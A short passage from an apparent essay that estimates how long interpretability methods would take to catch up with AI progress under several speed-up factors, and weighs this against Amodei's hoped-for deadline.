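The wait varies widely across METR's range of estimates. Suppose the job of translating a network doubled every year at the old pace, and AI speeds up progress in models but not in interpretability methods. At 1.1 times the old pace, the wait is about 14 years, and at 1.4 times it is about 36. At 1.9 times, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, the job grows faster than the methods do. These figures show why it matters whether AI speeds up interpretability as much as it speeds up everything else, but they are not forecasts, because benchmark scores are a poor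 measure of how hard a network is to translate.

Amodei hopes interpretability will succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful, which adds a deadline. Closing a hundredfold gap in two years would require the methods' reach to grow tenfold each year if the target stays fixed, and twentyfold if it doubles every year.
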